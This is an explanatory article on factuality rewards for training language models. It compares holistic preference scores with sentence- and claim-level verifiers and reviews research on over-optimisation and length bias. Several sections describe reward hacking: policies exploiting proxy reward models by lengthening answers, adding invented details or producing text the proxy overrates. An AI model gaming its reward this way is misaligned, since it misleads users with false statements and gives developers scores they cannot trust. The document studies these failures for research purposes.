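# Sentence-level and entity-level rewards for factual accuracy in generated text, compared with single preference scores

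## Rewards, factual errors and how errors are detected

A factuality reward is a score that developers use to train a language model to state fewer falsehoods. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program grades them, and the training procedure makes answers with high grades more likely. The grade may be a single number for the whole answer, usually from a holistic reward model, a second model trained on human or machine preferences between answers. It may also come from separate verdicts on each sentence (a sentence-level reward) or on named units of content such as single claims or clinical findings (a component-level reward).

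Suppose a user asks who runs the chip company NVIDIA, and a model answers: "Jensen Huang is the chief executive of NVIDIA. He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas. It designs graphics processors." The second sentence is false because NVIDIA was founded in California, but the person and year are correct. A scorer could give the whole answer a middling grade, give it a zero because it contains an error, mark down only the second sentence, or mark down only the claim about Texas. These grades push the model in different directions. It might learn to write "California", but it might equally learn to leave out the place, drop the sentence, or decline such questions. The last three changes remove the false claim without adding a true one.

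### Errors against a source and errors about the world

A scorer can compare a sentence with a given source or with the world. Factual consistency, which many papers call faithfulness, is agreement with a given source, such as a passage, an image or a patient record. Factuality is agreement with the world, and checking it takes outside evidence. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true. A reward for consistency would penalise this answer, but a reward for factuality would not.

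An older pair of terms sorts hallucinations by their relation to the input. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input neither supports nor refutes. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and answers with details of its unique collections.

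Definitions of "extrinsic" hallucination vary in breadth. Bang and colleagues use the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they treat factuality separately. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but has not hallucinated. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, use the term more broadly, for both invented knowledge and mistakes such as wrong dates. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, define it by what the training data can verify, but they measure it by checking claims against retrieved documents, so their figures measure what Bang and colleagues call factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*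 (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks partly compares definitions. A published hallucination rate therefore means little without its definition. From here on, "hallucination" means a statement that its source contradicts or does not support, or that is false about the world.

### How a reward changes a model

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and by drawing one token after another it produces a response $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the grade for that response. Training looks for the weights that maximise

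$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses that the model writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized, and the second term as a whole is the KL penalty.

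The penalty is often small. If training has made a response ten times more likely, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.001$, the setting that Chen, Asai and colleagues chose for the model Qwen3-8B, the penalty is 0.0023, compared with a reward of 1 for an answer without errors. It can be larger for long answers, whose probability can change by much more than a factor of ten. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the penalty to preserve the correct answers that the original model already gave. It also limits over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the text gets worse. However, Wang and colleagues removed the penalty.

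A raw reward of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own, because it may be good for a hard question but poor for an easy one. Training procedures therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the model's typical reward on that prompt. They make the response's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, takes its baseline from a second network, called the value model or critic, which learns to predict the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. PPO also limits the size of each policy update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction indicated by its advantage, that token no longer contributes to the update. The value model, which is typically as large as the policy, adds the most to PPO's computing requirements.

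Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r(x,y_i) - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

If a verifier gives four answers the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The first answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. In this basic form, every token shares the advantage of its answer, so training would make the two correct sentences about NVIDIA more or less likely together with the false one. When all four answers earn the same reward, the advantages are all zero, so the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation.

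Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a baseline nor fresh answers during training. It works from pairs of responses to one prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Each fraction compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the chosen response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's, and $\beta$ again controls how far the model may drift from the reference. For factuality, a verifier can supply the pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten responses to each prompt, scored each for factual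 precision (the share of its claims that are correct) and kept the pair with the widest gap, requiring a gap of more than 0.1 and lengths within a tenth of each other. The more factual response tends to be shorter, so without the length condition DPO trains the model to give much shorter answers.

The choice among these algorithms may matter less than their differences suggest. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published factuality methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three methods that learn from answers generated during training (with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO) performed about as well as the two that learn from stored preference data, and neither group differed clearly from the model before retraining. The researchers trained each method only once and on smaller budgets than the original papers, so this is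 weak evidence about training at full scale.

### Finding the errors automatically

These rewards require a program that can tell true sentences from false ones fast enough to grade thousands of answers. When a source text is available, the simplest such program is an entailment model, which classifies a statement as implied by the source, contradicted by it or neither. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an easy example, in which a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a summary places it in Rome. A summary is harder to judge if it adds to an article on Paris the claim that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. Because the article does not mention rainforests, an entailment model given only that article can detect that the claim is unsupported but cannot establish that it is false. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations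 in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) likewise describes entailment methods as promising for widely used languages, especially when the text clearly contradicts its source.

Checking answers written without a source takes more steps. A program splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, then retrieves evidence for each claim and checks it. (Medicine also has labelling tools that look for clinical findings instead of claims.) *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure widely known. The method was designed for biographies, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source. It scores individual facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is the share of facts in a response that are supported, averaged over the responses in which the model did not decline to answer.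 The score rests on the assumptions that support is never debatable, that every fact has equal weight, and that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

FActScore measures only precision. Min and colleagues include a biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

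SAFE (2024) extended the method beyond biographies. It added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones, and it searches the web for evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both earlier tools extract everything, including opinions and trivia. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE produced the claim that Longwood House is a place, and then three more overlapping claims about the same museum. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle. When three raters compared the two tools' lists of claims, they preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements.

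The false sentence about NVIDIA shows a problem with extracting claims. A splitter that looks at one sentence at a time might turn "He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas" into "He co-founded the company", "He co-founded the company in 1993" and "He co-founded the company in Texas". These claims are useless on their own because they don't identify the man or the company, and a web search would return pages about other founders of other firms. Song and colleagues found this fault in FActScore's output, where a biography of Lanny Flaherty yielded the claim "His notable film credits include The Game."

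SAFE revises claims that are unclear out of context after extracting them, which takes extra computation. VeriScore instead gives the extractor up to three sentences before the one in question and one after it, so that it can write a self-contained claim such as "Jensen Huang co-founded NVIDIA in 1993 in Texas". VeriScore then uses the claim as a search query, and a language model reads up to ten results and decides whether they support every part of it. This claim would fail because the results would support the founder and the year but not Texas.

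Once the pronouns are resolved, the finer split gives this sentence two correct claims and one false one. The other two sentences each add one correct claim, so the answer scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8. VeriScore treats the event as a single false claim, so the answer scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. An all-or-nothing reward gives 0. The verifier makes no mistakes in any of these cases, and the scores differ only because each method grades a different unit of text.

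SAFE and VeriScore also try to reward completeness. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, precision is $P = S/T$ and recall is $R = \min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of facts a full answer should contain. The reported score, F1@K, is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Because there is no list of all the facts an answer should contain, VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims produced by the models being compared. Amatya and colleagues used $K = 20$ for biographies. With that value, an answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26. Changing the pool of models changes $K$, and in their tests this alone could shift the score of identical responses by more than 0.1.

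These tools were first used to measure finished models, where speed mattered little. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, which takes about 100 seconds. Their replacement extracts and checks the claims in one call and runs 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's, though this measures agreement with another program, not with people. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept the original steps but ran them in parallel, cutting the time from two minutes to under five seconds, which made VeriScore usable as a reward during training. Checking claims one by one has other drawbacks, including repeated searches for related claims, as *EAVer* (2026) notes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as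 its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

### How far verifiers agree with people

The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score for each of the three systems that Min and colleagues tested in 2023. These scores are averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, and Min and colleagues describe their estimator as "not perfect in individual judgments". ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately but often gave a less accurate total, because most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported facts. The total is what matters for ranking models, but a reward is applied to particular answers, so an accurate average is less reassuring there.

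Human annotators do not fully agree with one another either. In a study by Song and colleagues, three annotators judged 50 claims against search results and were unanimous on 82% of them. Across 320 claims, the annotators found that the evidence supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so a low score mostly reflects claims for which the search found no adequate evidence, and some of those will be true.

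In the most recent audit, two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while the two people matched each other on 78% (a kappa of 0.50). This doesn't show that VeriScore is better than a person, because the consensus presumably leaves out the claims that the two people disputed, which are the hard ones. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Its acceptances can therefore mostly be trusted, but about a third of its rejections were of claims that both people thought the evidence supported. A reward built on these verdicts would penalize the model for true statements fairly often.

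Claim extraction is also inconsistent. In the same study, two runs of VeriScore on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The choice of evidence matters more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Huang and Chen (2024) had reported in *FactAlign* that swapping Google for Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The two results are partly compatible, because counts can correlate closely across answers even when they all shift downwards, and a search across Wikipedia can find more evidence than one person's article contains. Amatya and colleagues'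 result is more worrying for a reward, which would penalise a true claim missing from the chosen source as much as an invented one.

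## A single preference score and how optimising it fails

A holistic reward model learns from thousands of comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The annotator is often a person, but the choice can also come from another language model or from the upvotes that each answer received on a website. The reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, where $\phi$ denotes the model's adjustable weights.

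Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in DPO. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means minimising the pairwise logistic loss over chosen responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$:

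$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and training would adjust the scores more strongly to reverse their order. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a score means little on its own, and a score of zero does not mean "no errors". DPO uses the same loss but replaces the two scores with the policy's own probability ratios, so it needs no separate reward model.

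The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. If annotators tend to choose answers with apt examples or a suitable tone, the reward model can learn to score those qualities. It also learns how to trade them off, because annotators often choose between a more complete answer and a clearer one. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developers have used such models for tasks that are hard to judge automatically, including summarisation and general assistance.

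Small reward models of this kind can also compete with much larger general-purpose models. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 judges on long answers, mostly by checking whether they ranked one good response above three worse ones. A scalar reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 74.9, about the same as two large models from 2025, GPT-4.1 (74.6) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4). Except on the mathematics questions, other language models had decided which response was best, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure agreement with people. The small model also scored only 57.3 on answers based on retrieved documents, compared with 70.6 for GPT-4.1.

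### What one number leaves out

Suppose a user again asks who runs NVIDIA. The short answer names Jensen Huang as chief executive and says that he co-founded the company in 1993. The long answer also names him and adds that the company designs graphics processors and has its headquarters in Santa Clara, and that Huang studied at Oregon State and Stanford, but it wrongly dates the founding to 1995. An annotator might prefer the long answer because it is more informative, or because the wrong date is easy to miss. Either way, the training data for this pair record only that the long answer won, not that its date is wrong. Minimising the loss then raises the long answer's score relative to the short one's.

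Other pairs might teach the reward model to penalise false dates, but correct details can still offset that penalty in the total score. Suppose the model adds 0.1 for each correct detail and subtracts 0.2 for each false one. The short answer has three correct details (chief executive, co-founder, 1993) and scores 0.3. The long answer has six correct details and one false one, so it scores 0.4, the same as an answer with four correct details and no errors. If a GRPO group contained only the short and long answers, the long one would have a positive advantage, and training would make all its tokens more likely, including "1995".

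The score still favours a correction. With the right year, the long answer would score 0.7. If the model also wrote that version, the version with the error would score below the group's average, and training would favour "1993". So training on a single score can improve accuracy when the sampled answers include a corrected version, which is most likely when the model has already partly learned the fact. When it hasn't, adding more details is the easier way to raise the score.

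### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates the judgement it was trained on, so optimising a policy far enough against its score will eventually lead to outputs where the two differ. Measuring this with people would require many new judgements at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score along the way.

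They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the policy's weights. To put the amount of optimisation on one scale, Gao and colleagues used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-$n$ that divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, and a simple curve fitted each result. Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak:

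| | Gold score at distance $d$ | Peak at | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d = \alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's faults pull it down later. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

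For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score is 1.6 at $d = 2$, peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, falls back to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and reaches zero at $d = 10$. By then the optimisation has gained nothing, although the proxy score would have risen steadily. A distance of 5 corresponds to a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples, with a divergence of about 10, so the peak in this example is out of practical reach. If $\beta$ is 0.2 instead, the peak is half as high and comes at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples.

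The coefficients for reinforcement learning come from a separate fit. Putting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ into the second formula gives a peak at $d \approx 8{,}100$, which has no practical meaning, while $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ give a peak at $d \approx 4.5$. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be excessive for the other.

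Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and more preference data generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline mostly to the proxy scoring text unlike anything in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may score answers higher the longer they get, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any in those pairs. The researchers also give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 1,000, the proxy's top response was a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the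 gold model at −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, though, and the gold score for this one recovered with still larger samples. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as ending the run sooner. It did not raise the best gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold model also leaves out annotator error, which matters for factuality. If human annotators miss a false date, even a perfect copy of their preferences would reward it.

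Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the coefficient that limits how far a model drifts from its starting point, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As drift increased, win rates rose and then fell. With loose limits, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with it hardly declined.

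The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the data support the hump shape more firmly than the exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

These experiments left open how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the original policy is at most

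$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum limits what any policy can gain while staying within a divergence of $K$. The second term depends on the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that always picked the best of these could gain no more than the expected maximum of $2pM$ normal draws, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by about 37%.

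They tested the dependence empirically with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms could not be distinguished for that proxy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better when the labels were noise-free. In practice, collecting more comparisons adds only a little more room for optimisation. This conclusion is provisional, because the researchers used a model in place of human annotators and selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy. The formula is also an upper bound that levels off as $K$ grows, so it doesn't by itself predict the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

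### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to web questions, upvotes on technical answers, and synthetic judgements of dialogue. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had improved within each group. This accounted for only 2% of the total gain on the web questions, 27% on the dialogues, and 53% on the technical answers, which were already close to the length limit. The rest of the gain came from moving to longer answers.

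Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers near a target length. On the web questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but that bias can't fully explain the wins, because taking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text on both datasets and won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty kept the length-trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.

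Some preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore counts the bias as a fault only when wordiness alone makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. Mathematics suits this test because a writer can stretch or shorten an answer without changing whether it is correct.

It is difficult to remove length bias without also losing the legitimate preference for longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the web-question data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy on human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. One of their other changes to reward-model training weakened the link with length without lowering accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy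 and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. It also lists hallucinated supporting details among what reward models overvalue. If so, a policy may score higher by inventing details, even if it doesn't write more.

### More facts and more false statements

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, counted the effect on factual errors. They started from Llama-2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written answers, and trained it further with DPO to follow instructions better. The fine-tuned model itself supplied the preferences by giving each response a single score. The new model won 72.9% of comparisons with the old one, and its biographies became 22% longer. The researchers then used FActScore to count correct and false facts per response, before and after this training:

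| | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 |
| Factual questions from AlpacaEval | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 |
| FAVA (knowledge-heavy instructions) | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 |

False facts increased on all three sets, but the share of added facts that were false varied. Biographies gained a net 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones, so about 70% of the added facts were false. The share was 47% on the AlpacaEval questions, lower than in the original answers, and only about 13% on FAVA. FActScore still fell slightly on FAVA because it averages precision over responses and gives a long, accurate answer no extra weight. These results support the claim that optimising a preference score can increase the number of false statements. The evidence that it also makes each statement less reliable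 comes mainly from biographies, where an answer about an obscure person soon goes beyond the facts the model has learned.

Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can also make it less accurate. In a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of retrieved documents as the chosen responses and the model's own biographies as the rejected ones. After DPO, false facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. A better judge would not have prevented this increase, because the chosen biographies were already more accurate. When they instead took both responses from the model's own output and ranked them by FActScore, false facts fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7. Their explanation is that the retrieved answers contained facts the model had not learned, so imitating them trained it to make claims with no basis in what it had learned.

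To address this, Lin and colleagues scored factual precision separately and used it to choose additional training pairs for questions that call for facts. Together with changes to the earlier fine-tuning, this produced biographies that averaged 25.9 correct and 28.5 false facts, and the model still won 51.2% of comparisons with the one trained on the preference score alone. They also tried choosing pairs by the sum of the two scores, with a weight of 5 on factuality. Compared with using separate pairs from the same starting model, this made almost no difference to FActScore (45.1 against 44.9) and lowered the win rate slightly, from 51.7% to 50.1%. A single score can therefore work reasonably well if it explicitly includes factuality, but an ordinary preference score reflects factuality only as far as the judge notices it.

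A replication by Amatya and colleagues did not support the claim that this method preserves helpfulness. At the same model size, their version scored 54.2 on FActScore for biographies, above the published 47.9, but its win rate was 37.7%, below the published 51.2%. The team had to use substitutes for the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and for the original judge, which was no longer available. These substitutions may explain part of the gap.

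### Where in the answer the error falls

How much a preference score discourages false statements depends on whether the reward model can detect them, which in long answers varies with their position. Huang and colleagues tested this by generating answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and making two versions of each. They inserted a false statement in one version and a similar but true statement at the same point in the other, so that a judge could not choose by length or style. They tested two models from 2024, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, which was prompted to judge between the two versions.

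GPT-4o generally became less accurate as the answers grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. The scalar reward model handled length better, but it was most accurate when the error came late in the text. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the texts in each training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only in what follows, so the model may learn to give more weight to the later part of its input. The test included only one model of each type, so other scalar reward models may not have this weakness, and newer ones may do better. A policy trained against this one would on average be penalised less for a wrong founding date in its opening paragraph than for the same mistake at the end.

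## Scoring each sentence separately

When a reward model judges each sentence separately, a wrong date in the opening paragraph can lower the reward as much as one at the end. Papers call such rewards "fine-grained", but the term covers three separate design choices: the unit of text being scored, the point in the answer where training applies the reward, and the number of qualities scored separately. A method can make any one of these finer without changing the others.

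### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

In FLAME, Lin and colleagues judged single facts but used the verdicts only to rank whole responses. Rewards can also be more detailed than the labels used to train the reward model. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FoRAG*, build on a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in which the reward model learns a score for every token from labels that apply only to whole answers.

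A method can score several qualities but still judge and reward only whole answers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained separate reward models for different qualities of a reply, then combined the scores into a single reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) contrast their work with this approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

More recent methods combine these choices in different ways. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an answer's claims for recall, precision and truthfulness, but adds the scores and gives the whole response one advantage. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a verdict on a sentence of the model's reasoning to change the advantage of the tokens in that sentence. *BALTO* (2026) argues that detailed feedback alone does not determine how training should distribute credit.

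In FoRAG, Cai and colleagues trained models to write long answers from retrieved web pages and rewarded factual consistency with those pages. They call their method "doubly fine-grained" because they varied two parts of it, which are easy to confuse. The first is the unit of evaluation, which can be the whole answer, each sentence, or each subclaim within a sentence. The second is the reward model, which learns to predict the evaluator's scores and replaces the evaluator during training. It can produce one number for each unit, or score every token and combine the token scores into a number for the unit.

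In the paper's reward equation, the policy receives each score at the last token of a segment, even if the reward model works token by token. It receives one reward at the end of the answer when the evaluator judges whole answers, and one at the end of each sentence when the evaluator judges sentences.

Cai and colleagues give rewards to sentences rather than subclaims, because once a language model has rewritten a sentence as several claims, the claims no longer correspond to particular words in the answer. The sentence score is the average, minimum or maximum of the subclaim scores. "He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas" contains two correct subclaims and one false one, so it scores 0.67 by the average, 0 by the minimum and 1 by the maximum. The minimum gives the same result as judging the sentence as a whole, while the error doesn't affect the maximum.

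### Marking errors instead of choosing between answers

Wu and colleagues made all three choices finer at once in their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The method is still a clear example of how a sentence-level reward works, but its results are now mainly of historical interest because the team tested it on T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters.

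Each prompt contained a question and several Wikipedia passages, and the model had to answer from the passages. Wu and colleagues use the term factuality, but by the definitions used here they measured factual consistency. They first fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the words that contained errors in this model's answers to another 2,853 training questions. They labelled the marked text as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or as contradicted or unsupported by the Wikipedia passages. They also noted missing information and rewrote the answer to correct it.

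For the comparison with ordinary preference training, the same group of annotators compared four answers to each question in pairs and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Marking errors and choosing between answers each took about six minutes per question.

The units of the reward depended on where annotators agreed. Two annotators seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences. For irrelevance and the related faults, they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, the pieces left after splitting a sentence at commas and semicolons. They agreed on whether an answer was complete in 85% of cases. Wu and colleagues accordingly trained three reward models:

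| Quality | Unit judged | Output | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (including repetition and coherence) | Sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 69.6% of sub-sentences |
| Factual consistency | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 77.8% of sentences |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 | 70.9% of pairs |

The ordinary preference model predicted the annotators' choice in 57.2% of pairs. The factual model's accuracy was about 20 points higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models had different tasks. Random guessing would predict the right choice in about half of the pairs. In the factual model's training data, 68% of the labelled sentences had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would have scored about 68% if the test data had a similar mix. The completeness model is a closer comparison, since it also ranked pairs. But Wu and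 colleagues derived its pairs automatically from the annotators' corrected answers, and those labels may have been more consistent than direct human choices.

During training, the reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

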